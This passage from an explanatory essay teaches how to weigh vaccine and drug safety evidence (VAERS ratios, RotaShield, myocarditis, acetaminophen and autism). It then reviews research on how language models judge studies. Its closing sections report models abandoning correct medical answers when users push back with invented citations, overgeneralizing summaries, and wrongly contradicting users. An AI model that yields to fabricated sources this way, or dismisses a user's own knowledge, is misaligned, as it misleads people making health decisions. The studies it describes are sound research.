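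V could still be harmless, because the confidence interval allows only for luck and not for who had the vaccine. Morris gives the example of heart attacks, which naturally turn up more often in reports on shingles vaccines, given mostly to older adults, than in reports on MMR vaccines, given mostly to children. If all of V's reports came from people over 65 and most of the others came from younger people, the numbers might break down like this:

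| | Vaccine V | Other vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from people over 65 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Strokes among them | 400 (2%) | 1,600 (2%) |
| Reports from younger people | 0 | 320,000 |
| Strokes among them | 0 | 400 (0.125%) |
| Strokes in all reports | 2% | 0.5% |

Among people over 65, strokes make up the same share of reports for V as for other vaccines, so the PRR in that age group is 1. The original ratio came entirely from age. An analyst can check for this by comparing V only with other vaccines for older people.

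The ratio also depends on reports that have nothing to do with strokes. Suppose 10,000 people with sore arms hadn't reported them. V would then have 400 strokes among 10,000 reports, or 4%, and the PRR would double from 4 to 8 even though the number of strokes hadn't changed. The ratio can also miss a real harm. If V doubled the risk of every event and people reported them all as usual, each event's share of the reports would stay the same, and so would its PRR.

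So a high ratio is a safety signal, a reason to investigate, and publication doesn't change that. This matters for the woman's two papers because either could be a disproportionality analysis. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) describe an exponential increase in such papers, helped by free public databases, and warn that misinterpreted results have caused unjustified alarm. In *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults*, McCormick (2026) reports on another recent VAERS paper, which found that hepatitis reports were more likely to be serious in children than in adults. That finding can't show whether any vaccine raises the risk of hepatitis, though a reader who saw only the title might easily think it did.

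### 300 deaths against 3,800

If somebody knows how many people had a vaccine, they can compare the number of reports with the number of events expected by chance. Suppose 10 million people have had V, most of them elderly, and people like them die at a rate of 2% a year, which is 200,000 deaths a year. Even if V had no effect, about 3,800 people would die in the week after their shot, compared with the 300 such deaths reported to VAERS.

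The count therefore gives no reason to think that V kills people. We could infer harm only if there were more deaths after vaccination than usual, and 300 is about a thirteenth of the usual number. The expected figure is rough because very ill people often put off vaccination, but even if this cut it by two-thirds, we would still expect about 1,300 deaths.

Most of the missing deaths probably went unreported, so the 300 reports don't show that V is safe or that it saved 3,500 lives. When a man with advanced heart disease dies five days after a shot, his family and doctor may never think to report it to VAERS. If V did cause 200 extra deaths, the total would rise from 3,800 to 4,000, and the number of reports could easily stay at 300.

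Morris suggests accounting for this by dividing the reporting rate by the background rate, then working out how much under-reporting it would take for the true rate to exceed the background. Here, 300 divided by 3,800 is about 0.08, so there would be an excess only if VAERS was missing more than 12 of every 13 deaths. That much under-reporting would be extreme for anaphylaxis, but it is quite plausible for deaths of old people that nobody connects with a vaccine, so the comparison is too weak to settle the matter.

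How much a handful of reports can show depends largely on how common the event is. In April 2021, six reports of a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets led US regulators to pause the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. The condition was so unusual that six cases were hard to explain by chance, whereas six strokes among elderly people would have attracted no attention. By May 2023, investigators had attributed nine deaths from the clotting condition to the vaccine.

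### From a signal to an answer

Investigators follow up a signal with active surveillance, in which they search the medical records of a defined population instead of waiting for reports. CDC's main system for this is the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which uses electronic records from health care organizations around the country. Those records show who had the vaccine and who later had a stroke, whether or not anyone suspected a connection.

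Vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in many ways, so the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. For COVID-19 vaccines, the VSD compared vaccinated people with other vaccinated people (HCSRN, 2023). If someone developed heart inflammation on 3 June, for example, analysts compared everyone who was 1 to 21 days past a shot on that date with people who were 22 to 42 days past one. The two groups matched on age group, sex, race and location. Because both were observed on the same date, a heatwave or a wave of infections would affect them equally.

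A self-controlled case series compares people with themselves at different times. Researchers include only people who had both the vaccine and the event, then check whether events were more frequent during a risk period after the shot. Suppose they count strokes over the 84 days after people receive V. If V had no effect and strokes occurred at a steady rate of ten a day, there would be 210 in the first 21 days and 630 in the remaining 63. If they found 315 in the first 21 days and 630 later, the early rate would be 1.5 times the later one.

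Smoking, sex, lifelong illness and wealth cannot explain a difference between the two periods, because each person has the same history in both. Things that change over a few weeks, such as the season or a passing illness that delays the shot, can still distort the comparison. The method also cannot detect a harm that builds up slowly over years, since it would affect both periods.

Doctors may also examine individual cases in a causality assessment, checking whether the diagnosis is right, whether something else could explain it, whether the timing fits, and whether other evidence shows that the vaccine can cause such an event. For many reports, the diagnosis can't be confirmed. In *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine*, 28 of 42 reports of possible Guillain-Barré syndrome either lacked enough information or didn't fit the definition of the disease.

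Case review works best for events with a distinctive cause. A doctor can recognize the clotting disorder from the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by its unusual blood results, but a stroke that V caused might look like any other stroke in a 70-year-old. So for V, comparing rates is likely to be much more informative than reviewing the 400 reports one at a time.

### Three signals

The vaccine RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By June 1999, nine months after its approval, VAERS had ten reports of intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. By July there were 15, and CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated.

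Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June. Someone applying the reasoning used for the 300 deaths might have told a worried parent that the vaccine was fine because there were fewer cases than expected.

RotaShield did raise the risk of intussusception. Researchers later estimated that VAERS captured 47% of cases after the vaccine. At that rate, 11 reports would mean about 23 cases, and the real number was probably higher, since few doctors had heard of the problem yet. A study comparing infants who had the blockage with similar infants who didn't found that the risk rose more than twentyfold in the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. That came to roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.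 The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. VAERS can't prove cause, but anyone who dismissed the reports for that reason would have missed a real risk.

**mRNA vaccines and myocarditis, 2021.** Myocarditis is inflammation of the heart muscle. In spring 2021, VAERS began receiving reports of it in young men, typically within days of a second dose of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine. CDC researchers eventually counted about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17 in the week after the shot. They would have expected one or two.

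The VSD's main analysis, which pooled people of all ages over three weeks, found no signal. Among people aged 12 to 39 in the first week, the rate was about ten times that of the comparison period, which amounted to around six extra cases per million doses. The FDA added a warning to the vaccines' labels in June 2021, and CDC later concluded that the link was causal. The reports were right about young men, and large studies can miss a harm concentrated in one group when they average over everyone. But the reports did not show that a 70-year-old woman faced the same risk.

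**The bivalent vaccine and stroke, 2023.** This case is the closest to vaccine V, and the signal came from active surveillance. In January 2023, CDC and the FDA announced a possible excess of ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery, in VSD data on people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. Among about 550,000 people, 130 had strokes in the first three weeks after the booster and 92 in the next three. After adjustment, the early rate was about 1.5 times the later one, a statistically significant difference.

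The agencies checked other data, including VAERS, Medicare records and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and found no similar signal. They said a real risk was very unlikely and kept recommending the booster. A self-controlled case series published in 2024 looked at about 11,000 Medicare patients who had strokes after an updated booster and found no significant rise overall. But in the subgroup who had the Pfizer booster together with a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine, there were about 3 extra strokes per 100,000 doses in the fourth to sixth weeks. The same researchers found a slight rise after the flu vaccine alone, so the booster may not have been responsible.

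The first result may have been due to chance. The VSD monitored 23 serious outcomes for the original COVID-19 vaccines, and if each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about one in five. Alternatively, the later three weeks may have had unusually few strokes. In January 2023, it would have been wrong to tell a user either that no data linked the booster to strokes or that the booster caused them. The signal was worth following up, and the results were mostly reassuring.

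### How people read VAERS

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which runs FactCheck.org and published Morris's paper, has surveyed Americans about their understanding of side effect reports. *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination* (Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2022, 74% weren't sure whether the deaths reported in VAERS had been confirmed as caused by COVID-19 vaccination, 19% correctly answered that they had not, and 7% thought they had. By August, those shares were 63%, 27% and 10%. Only 34% knew that an "adverse event" can be either serious or minor.

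People who think the deaths reported to VAERS are confirmed are also more likely to believe that COVID-19 vaccines have killed thousands of Americans. In an April 2022 survey, 55% of them believed this, while 71% of people who knew the deaths were unconfirmed rejected it. The survey can't show which belief came first, and someone who already thinks vaccines are deadly has a reason to trust the count. As of March 2023, VAERS had 19,476 reports of deaths after COVID-19 vaccination. CDC had identified nine as caused by a vaccine, all involving Johnson & Johnson's, though there may have been others it could not tie to a vaccine.

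Much of what people find online about VAERS doesn't help them understand it. Jamieson and colleagues took a random sample of web items that mentioned VAERS and had drawn some public interaction. Of the 92 they could still read, 77 asserted or assumed that vaccines were unsafe, though this includes items that merely listed reported incidents. Only 24 described VAERS data accurately, and half of those were fact-checks. Public officials have also presented such reports as proof of harm. Since most people in the surveys were unsure rather than mistaken, someone who pastes a count of deaths into a chatbot may not know what the count measures.

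### Changes in 2026

On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public dashboard for reports on drugs, vaccines and other products. In its announcement, the FDA listed VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, but also said that AEMS will display VAERS data and that the agency manages VAERS jointly with CDC. VAERS has still continued to take reports. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that it was unclear how anyone would check them for credibility at that speed.

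On 8 October, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced further changes to how the government handles reported vaccine injuries (HHS, 2026). According to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*, the changes include a proposal to pay doctors for filing VAERS reports, a requirement that electronic health records capture vaccine-related adverse events, a contract to update VAERS, and a clinic for people who fall ill after vaccination.

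Jake Scott, a physician, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the payments and the clinic will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise, because both collect people's beliefs about the cause without verifying them. He doesn't object to making VAERS easier to use, and more complete reporting could help investigators find a problem like RotaShield's sooner. But if the payments go ahead, reports from before and after won't be comparable, and a rise in VAERS reports could reflect a new billing code rather than a more dangerous vaccine.

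## How to tell an unrepresentative study from an important one

The woman deciding about vaccine V could reasonably object that being outnumbered doesn't make her two papers wrong. Sometimes the study that disagrees with the others is the first one done properly. In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, found slightly more heart disease among the women on hormones. The women who took hormones in the earlier studies had chosen to, and they were probably healthier and wealthier to begin with. Many papers shared that flaw, so their agreement was weak evidence that hormones prevented heart disease.

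### Why a study might disagree

An outlying result can come from chance, from bias, from a real difference in the people or outcomes studied, or from a better method.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose one of the woman's papers found 50% more strokes after V, a ratio of 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.1 to 2.05. The other studies together give a ratio of 1.0, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.05. If V has the same effect everywhere, only about one study in 85 should differ from the rest by at least that much. But the chance that at least one of 40 studies will do so is better than one in three.

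Every study has flaws, so a reader who blames bias for a study's unusual result has to find a flaw that is big enough to explain why it differs from other studies and that pushes the result in the right direction. For example, stroke patients who were asked whether they'd had vaccine V may have searched their memories harder than healthy people did, which would exaggerate a link between the vaccine and stroke. Missing half the vaccinations would hide a link instead, because the unvaccinated group would include vaccinated people.

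A study and the wider evidence can also both be right, but about different people. For example, heart inflammation after mRNA vaccination is more common in young men than in the general population. This explanation is more believable if the researchers had a reason to expect a difference between groups before they saw the data.

A single study deserves more weight than many others if it fixes a flaw that the others share. The evidence is most convincing when researchers get the usual result with the usual method, then apply the fix to the same data and see the result disappear. It also helps to judge the method before looking at the result, or at least to ask whether the study would still seem good if it had come out the other way.

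### Why counting studies fails

Counting the studies for and against gives a study of 100 people the same weight as a study of a million. It also counts "no significant link" as evidence of "no link", which can be badly wrong. Suppose V raised the risk of stroke by 20%, and ten fairly small studies each found a ratio of 1.2 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.52. Every interval includes 1, which means no effect, so all ten teams would report no significant link and the count would be ten to none in V's favour.

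A meta-analysis combines the estimates instead of counting them. In the simplest version, each study gets a weight of

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by luck. Combining the ten studies this way still gives 1.2, but the interval narrows to between 1.11 and 1.29. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Combining studies doesn't remove a flaw they share, though. A meta-analysis of the early hormone studies would have given the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval.

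### Acetaminophen and autism

Acetaminophen (paracetamol, sold in the US as Tylenol) is the usual drug for pain and fever in pregnancy, and about half of pregnant women take it. In September 2025, the US government suggested that taking it during pregnancy might contribute to autism, and President Trump advised pregnant women to avoid it.

The government cited a review from the month before. In *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies of children whose mothers had taken the drug. Their abstract lists 27 studies that found more disorders among exposed children, 9 that found no association and 4 that found fewer disorders, which adds up to 40. The body of the paper gives 25, 7 and 5, plus 9 with mixed results. Only 8 of the 46 studies concern autism, and 2 of those analyze the same Swedish children.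 The other 38 are about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other developmental problems, so someone who tells a chatbot that "27 of 46 studies link Tylenol to autism" has misread a real paper.

Besides counting studies, Prada and colleagues scored each one for bias and strength. They decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured drug use and outcomes too differently. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with an association but couldn't establish cause. Their senior author, Andrea Baccarelli, disclosed that he had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over the drug. That is a good reason to check the scoring, but not to assume it's wrong.

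Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues published the study of Swedish children in *JAMA* in 2024. It covered nearly 2.5 million births from 1995 to 2019. According to Drexel University, where one of the study's senior authors works, 185,909 of the children had a record of exposure. In an ordinary comparison with the other children, they were about 5% more likely to have an autism diagnosis. When the researchers compared siblings, the ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04.

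### What comparing siblings fixes

Autism runs in families, and so do things that lead people to take painkillers. This can produce an association between painkillers and autism even if the drug doesn't cause autism.

Suppose acetaminophen has no effect on autism, but children in one-fifth of families have a 6% chance of being autistic and other children have a 1.5% chance. Mothers in the first group take acetaminophen in 70% of pregnancies, perhaps because they have more migraines, and the other mothers take it in 45%. Then 2.76% of exposed children would be autistic, compared with 2.04% of unexposed children, so an ordinary study would find autism 35% more common among exposed children.

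Researchers can avoid this by comparing two children of the same mother, one exposed and one not. Within each family in the example, both children have the same chance of being autistic, so the 35% increase disappears. The comparison removes the effect of anything siblings share, measured or not, such as their parents' long-term health and income. It also removes much of the genetic difference between families, though siblings don't inherit identical genes.

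The Swedish result is persuasive because both figures came from the same data. The ordinary analysis found the small increase, which disappeared when the researchers compared siblings. Prada and colleagues nevertheless rated the sibling analysis worse for confounding, meaning distortion by other differences between the groups, because siblings can differ in ways that matter, such as a fever in one pregnancy. But if fever raises both acetaminophen use and the chance of autism, it should make the drug look harmful, and the sibling comparison found no harm.

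### What it can miss

The more serious problem is that the Swedish records missed most acetaminophen use. Midwives asked women about their medicines but not specifically about acetaminophen, and only 7.5% of the children were recorded as exposed. Prada and colleagues cite three other Swedish studies from the same period in which 56% to 63% of women had taken it.

If half of the women took the drug but the records showed only 7.5% of them taking it, then about 46% of the children counted as unexposed were in fact exposed. A true 20% increase in autism would then look like an increase of about 10%. The Swedish sibling result would still rule out a 10% increase, because its interval stops at 4%.

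But a mother who takes acetaminophen in one pregnancy probably takes it in the next, so the error is likely to be worse among siblings. If 80% of the "unexposed" siblings had been exposed, a true 20% increase would look like about 3%, which the Swedish study couldn't rule out. This calculation treats all use alike. But if midwives mostly recorded women who took the drug often, the study was in effect comparing heavy use with light use, and a harm that grows with the dose should still have shown up.

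A sibling comparison also makes little use of most of the data, because only families whose children differ in both exposure and diagnosis provide much information about the drug's effect. A Norwegian study of ADHD had only 34 such pairs for long-term use. An earlier analysis from the same cohort had 134 pairs with different exposure and did find worse development after acetaminophen, though it measured development on a scale instead of counting diagnoses. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* (2026) points out, in a critique of the 46-study review, that over 31,000 participants remained in the Swedish study's sibling analysis.

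That critique also accepts the objection that sibling comparisons may remove part of a real effect if the biological steps between drug and disorder are shared within the family. This seems less worrying, because a change the drug causes in one pregnancy would normally be absent from the other, unless it somehow lasts.

### The reviews of 2026

D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, published a meta-analysis in January that put sibling comparisons first. They registered their plan with a public database and excluded studies that hadn't adjusted for other differences between mothers. For autism, the estimate fell as the requirements for including a study became stricter:

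| Studies included | Number | Odds ratio for autism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with adjusted estimates | 8 | 1.08 | 0.95 to 1.22 |
| Low risk of bias | 4 | 1.03 | 0.86 to 1.23 |
| Sibling comparisons | 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.03 |

Two earlier meta-analyses with looser requirements found about 1.19. We'd expect this pattern if family differences explain the association, but the intervals overlap too much for the pattern to be strong evidence.

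The last row mostly reflects the Swedish study, which accounts for 97% of the weight; a Japanese study accounts for the other 3%. HealthDay reported that the sibling studies of autism involved nearly 263,000 children, but 217,602 of those (83%) are the entire Japanese cohort, including children who provided no information about differences between siblings.

Still, the Japanese study is a useful check, because its records show exposure for 39% of the children, compared with 7.5% in the Swedish study. Its sibling estimate for autism was 0.86, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.16. It found no sign of harm, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 16% increase. The Swedish study is precise but missed most users.

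A Danish study in *JAMA Pediatrics* also found no link. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* reports that the study covered births from 1997 to 2022 and included a sibling analysis. But the researchers identified exposure from prescriptions, so they would have missed women who bought the drug over the counter. Because the Swedish study has the same weakness, this third study adds less evidence than its size suggests.

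Some recent reviews were reassuring, but *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis published in May 2026, found 18% higher odds of autism. In a September letter, *Comments on: Prenatal acetaminophen and autism*, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) argued that this result came from a single number that the reviewers had copied incorrectly. In a second letter, Teichmann, Guida and Wender (2026) questioned the figure that the reviewers took from the Swedish study. Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues (2026), who wrote the meta-analysis, published a reply the same day. A reader can settle at least part of this dispute by comparing the number in the meta-analysis with the Swedish paper's own figures of 1.05 and 0.98.

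### Both sides have papers

A pregnant woman worried about Tylenol could paste two peer-reviewed papers into a chatbot, the 46-study review and the May 2026 meta-analysis. She could add that Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where Baccarelli is dean, called the review's method a gold standard. Her sister could reply with D'Antonio and colleagues, the Danish study, and a *BMJ* review of nine systematic reviews, all of them also peer-reviewed. According to CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnancy not tied to autism, ADHD, review shows*, the *BMJ* review found no link.

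Counting reviews is no better than counting studies, because the reviews draw on many of the same studies. It is more useful to look at why they disagree, which here is mainly because they give different weight to the sibling comparisons. Someone who trusts those comparisons will conclude that family differences explain the association, while someone who thinks bad records have ruined them will rely on the ordinary studies and on small studies that measured the drug in blood or in a newborn's first stool. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* (2026) notes that these small studies report stronger associations but are underpowered and may suffer from selection bias.

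Overall, the evidence points away from acetaminophen causing autism. It doesn't exclude a small effect, and it is weaker for heavy use over many weeks. Even if the older figure of 1.19 were entirely due to the drug, and 20 in every 1,000 children would be autistic without it, the drug would add about 4 per 1,000. Untreated fever also has risks, including miscarriage and preterm birth.

The two sides also disagree less about what to do than their headlines suggest. Prada and colleagues conclude by recommending the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, under medical guidance, rather than a broad limit. D'Antonio and colleagues support using the drug as directed. An AI could tell the woman this without first persuading her about the sibling comparisons.

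### What a consensus is worth

Most people can't assess a sibling analysis, so they look at what experts agree on. This is sensible because experts have read more of the evidence and know the usual mistakes. Their agreement is worth most if they reached it separately and would have spoken up if they disagreed. If a hundred doctors are repeating one committee's advice, their agreement only shows what that committee thinks.

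The word "consensus" can also refer to one side of an argument. In 2021, a group of scientists and doctors published a consensus statement in *Nature Reviews Endocrinology* that called for caution about acetaminophen in pregnancy. *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD* reports that 26 of the 29 observational studies behind the statement had found a strong association with developmental disorders. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists responded by reassuring patients that the drug was safe. Ann Bauer, the statement's first author, also wrote the 46-study review with three others, so the two documents aren't independent support for the same view.

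The medical societies on the other side aren't fully independent either, since they all rely heavily on the Swedish study. If its records turned out to be useless, all of their cases for reassurance would weaken. The societies are also answering a slightly different question, because they can recommend acetaminophen as the first choice if they think it's better than the alternatives, even if its risk isn't zero.

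A consensus is most likely to mislead when every study has the same flaw, as the hormone studies did, or when experts have something to lose by dissenting. A user who thinks the experts are wrong about V would need to name the shared flaw and find a study that avoids it, not just mention past mistakes.

### When the authority stands accused of selecting

In November 2025, the CDC changed its web page on autism and vaccines, which had stated that there was no link. The agency now called the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies hadn't ruled out that infant vaccines might cause it. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said he had ordered the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 studies covering over 5 million people had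 found no link.

Each side was accusing the other of selecting evidence. Officials had one fair point, that most of the research concerned the MMR vaccine and a mercury-based preservative, not every vaccine that infants receive. But no amount of research could meet the standard of ruling out any possibility, because studies can only show that an effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than some amount. By the same standard, nobody could say that acetaminophen or bread doesn't cause autism.

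The change matters for AI models because many of them treat CDC as a reliable source. A model that had answered "CDC says there is no link" would have to reverse its answer overnight, even though the studies were the same. It could have avoided this by explaining what the studies found. When an agency changes its position, it is useful to ask which new evidence it relied on.

The second case began the same month with a memo from Vinay Prasad, the FDA's chief medical and scientific officer. He wrote that at least ten children had died because of COVID-19 vaccination, and that the agency had never publicly admitted it. He based the figure on a staff review of deaths reported to VAERS.

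The claim could be true, since CDC had already concluded that mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis in young people, and myocarditis can kill. But VAERS reports alone can't settle it. The preface to Morris's paper on vaccine safety monitoring cites the infectious disease specialist Paul Offit, who says that investigators would need autopsy reports and medical records that exclude other causes and show whether the child had COVID-19. As of December 2025, the FDA hadn't revealed how its staff had tied the deaths to the vaccines. CDC's conclusion about myocarditis, by contrast, drew on VAERS, two systems that search medical records, and a network of doctors who review individual cases.

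If a user cites the memo, an AI can say that a senior FDA official made the claim and explain what evidence would support it. It shouldn't dismiss the memo because of who wrote it or accept it because it came from the FDA. It should also check whether the agency has since released the case reviews, because the AI's training data may be out of date.

### How well models judge evidence

To apply any of this, a model has to recognize strong evidence. Early results, from models that are now very old, were not encouraging. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models mostly favoured pages that closely matched the question, and largely ignored things people care about, such as whether a page cited scientific references. They might therefore have favoured a page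 titled "Does vaccine V cause stroke?" over a better study whose title matched the question less closely.

Models can also make a study sound more general than it is, for example by turning "the treatment worked in this trial" into "the treatment works". Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested this in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), using 4,900 summaries from ten models. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate tended to make such claims more likely. Newer models may do better. Overgeneralizing is a particular danger with selective evidence, because overstating the woman's two papers makes them harder to weigh against the rest.

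Retracted papers are another problem, since a model may have learned a claim before the journal retracted the paper. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make two small open models forget 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about each claim and trained the models to forget the answers to one set. With one method, a model's accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on that set but only from 85% to 78% on the other, so it had mostly unlearned the wording of the questions.

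Another method removed much more from the second model, but the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 65% to 51%. The researchers had kept only questions that a model could already answer, so the high starting scores don't show how often models treat retracted claims as true. A model can also recall what a paper claimed without treating it as true. In practice, a chatbot should look up whether a paper has been retracted instead of relying on memory.

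*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. The models then saw up to 16 short summaries of related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they hadn't shown the models.

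Each forecast received a Brier score, (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that.

They still did better than chance. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they rated the true one higher about 75% and 74% of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and they overreacted to individual pieces of evidence, as did every other model in the study. If a model overreacts by a factor of two on the scale that Igoe and colleagues used, a result that it treats as multiplying the odds by 4 should multiply them by only 2.

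The models also sometimes misjudged relevance. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across the whole genome than to specific measurements more relevant to the hypothesis. That resembles preferring a count of 46 studies to the few that address the question. The order of the evidence affected the models too, so a chatbot that reads two alarming papers first may reach a different conclusion than if it had read them last.

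A clinical paper contains far more information than the brief, standardized data summaries used in the test, which also gives a model more ways to go wrong. Igoe and colleagues, most of whom work at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI for research, also trained a small open model on the task. Their best version scored 0.177 and ranked hypotheses better than either frontier model. When they trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its confidence remained reasonably well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones.

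## When AI models defer to cited evidence

The studies the woman cites about vaccine V are real, and specialists reviewed them before publication. The model makes mistakes and has never run a study, and whether to have the shot is her decision. Even together, these facts don't imply that the model should accept that V causes strokes, or even that it should keep its doubts to itself.

### The studies are real and reviewed

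Peer review doesn't check whether a result is typical, so a model that always deferred to peer-reviewed studies would give contradictory answers. It would tell the woman that V is dangerous, then tell her neighbour that V is safe if he pasted two of the papers that found no rise in strokes.

A model that defers to a paper still has to decide which part of it to rely on. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, these statements tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A model that defers to a pasted abstract may therefore accept a stronger claim than the researchers make in their discussion.

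### The model is fallible

Models have a mixed record with scientific literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a test in which three models missed more than 60% of the relevant papers on a topic. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models also give too much weight to multiple reports of one trial, so if the woman's two papers shared the same patients, a model might count those patients twice. But *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models rated the strength of evidence in papers on cancer-causing microbes much as experts did.

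A model can be wrong, so it should show its sources and level of confidence, and change its answer when the woman points out an error. It doesn't have to adopt her conclusion, because she can be wrong too. A model that always deferred would be right on disputed questions exactly as often as its users. That would be an improvement with a specialist who had studied V for years, but probably not with someone who had read two papers.

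### The decision is hers

A model can defer to the woman's decision without deferring to her on the facts. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a test of how models handle long conversations, scores the two separately. Most of its rules cover whether the model's judgments follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings. Another covers whether it leaves personal decisions to the user. Under that rule, a model can give firm advice, but it fails if it keeps insisting after the user has declined or makes further help conditional on the user following its recommendation.

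So if the woman hears about the larger studies and still skips V, a model can help her think about other ways to avoid infection. It should also defer to her on how much a risk matters. If V did cause one stroke per 100,000 doses, she might reasonably fear a stroke more than the disease. But her fear doesn't affect whether the rate is one in 100,000 or zero.

Sometimes a model should take the user's word on facts too. Mike Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, argues that information tools couldn't work otherwise. He imagines a spreadsheet that rejects a user's expected income because it is double last year's, when the user knows that a new contract is coming. In a real case, he was testing a tool he had built to identify film scenes and described a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was playing on his television. The model told him firmly that he was probably misremembering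 it. He also describes a coding assistant that kept replacing the name of a new AI model with an older one because it took the new name for a mistake. The woman could run into the same problem if one of her papers came out after the model's training and the model told her that it didn't exist.

In each of these cases, the user knows something that the model has no access to. The same is true when the woman describes her own medical history or what her doctor told her, so the model should usually believe her. But she has no such advantage on the 38 studies she hasn't read. Caulfield himself says that people often welcome corrections about health and money. He objects to a rule that a model must always correct users who are wrong, since the model may be the one that is wrong.

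### Good and bad reasons to change an answer

Regressive yielding means changing a right answer to a wrong one after the user objects, and progressive yielding means changing a wrong answer to a right one. The terms come from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models from 2024 (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) by disputing their answers to maths and medical questions. The weakest rebuttal only contradicted the model. The next added a claim to expertise, the third added an argument, and the strongest added a citation, which another AI model had invented.

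The models yielded in 58% of cases, switching from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Simple contradictions produced the most switches to right answers, while rebuttals citing nonexistent work produced the most switches to wrong ones.

The 58% is easy to misread because Fanous and colleagues call both kinds of change sycophancy, even though three-quarters of the changes improved the answer. Whether a change is sycophantic depends on what caused it. The model is responding to evidence if it revises its answer because the woman shows that it misread a table, or because her objection makes it recheck its work and it finds a mistake. If it switches only because she is annoyed, the change is sycophantic even if the new answer is right.

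The result also depends on which model marks the answers. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the fake-citation test on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4o marked 23% of the exchanges as sycophantic, but Gemini 3.8 Flash marked only 10%. By the researchers' own scoring, 20 of the 40 exchanges Gemini flagged were not sycophantic. In nine of them, Luna had rightly corrected a mistake, and in eleven it had kept a right answer that Gemini marked as wrong. The remaining 20, or 5% of the total, look like real sycophancy.

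Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran a much larger test, with 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The simulated user made a false medical claim, either along with the question or after the model had answered correctly, and supported it with no source, one invented source or several. This is how often the models accepted the claim:

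| Support for the false claim | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several invented sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |

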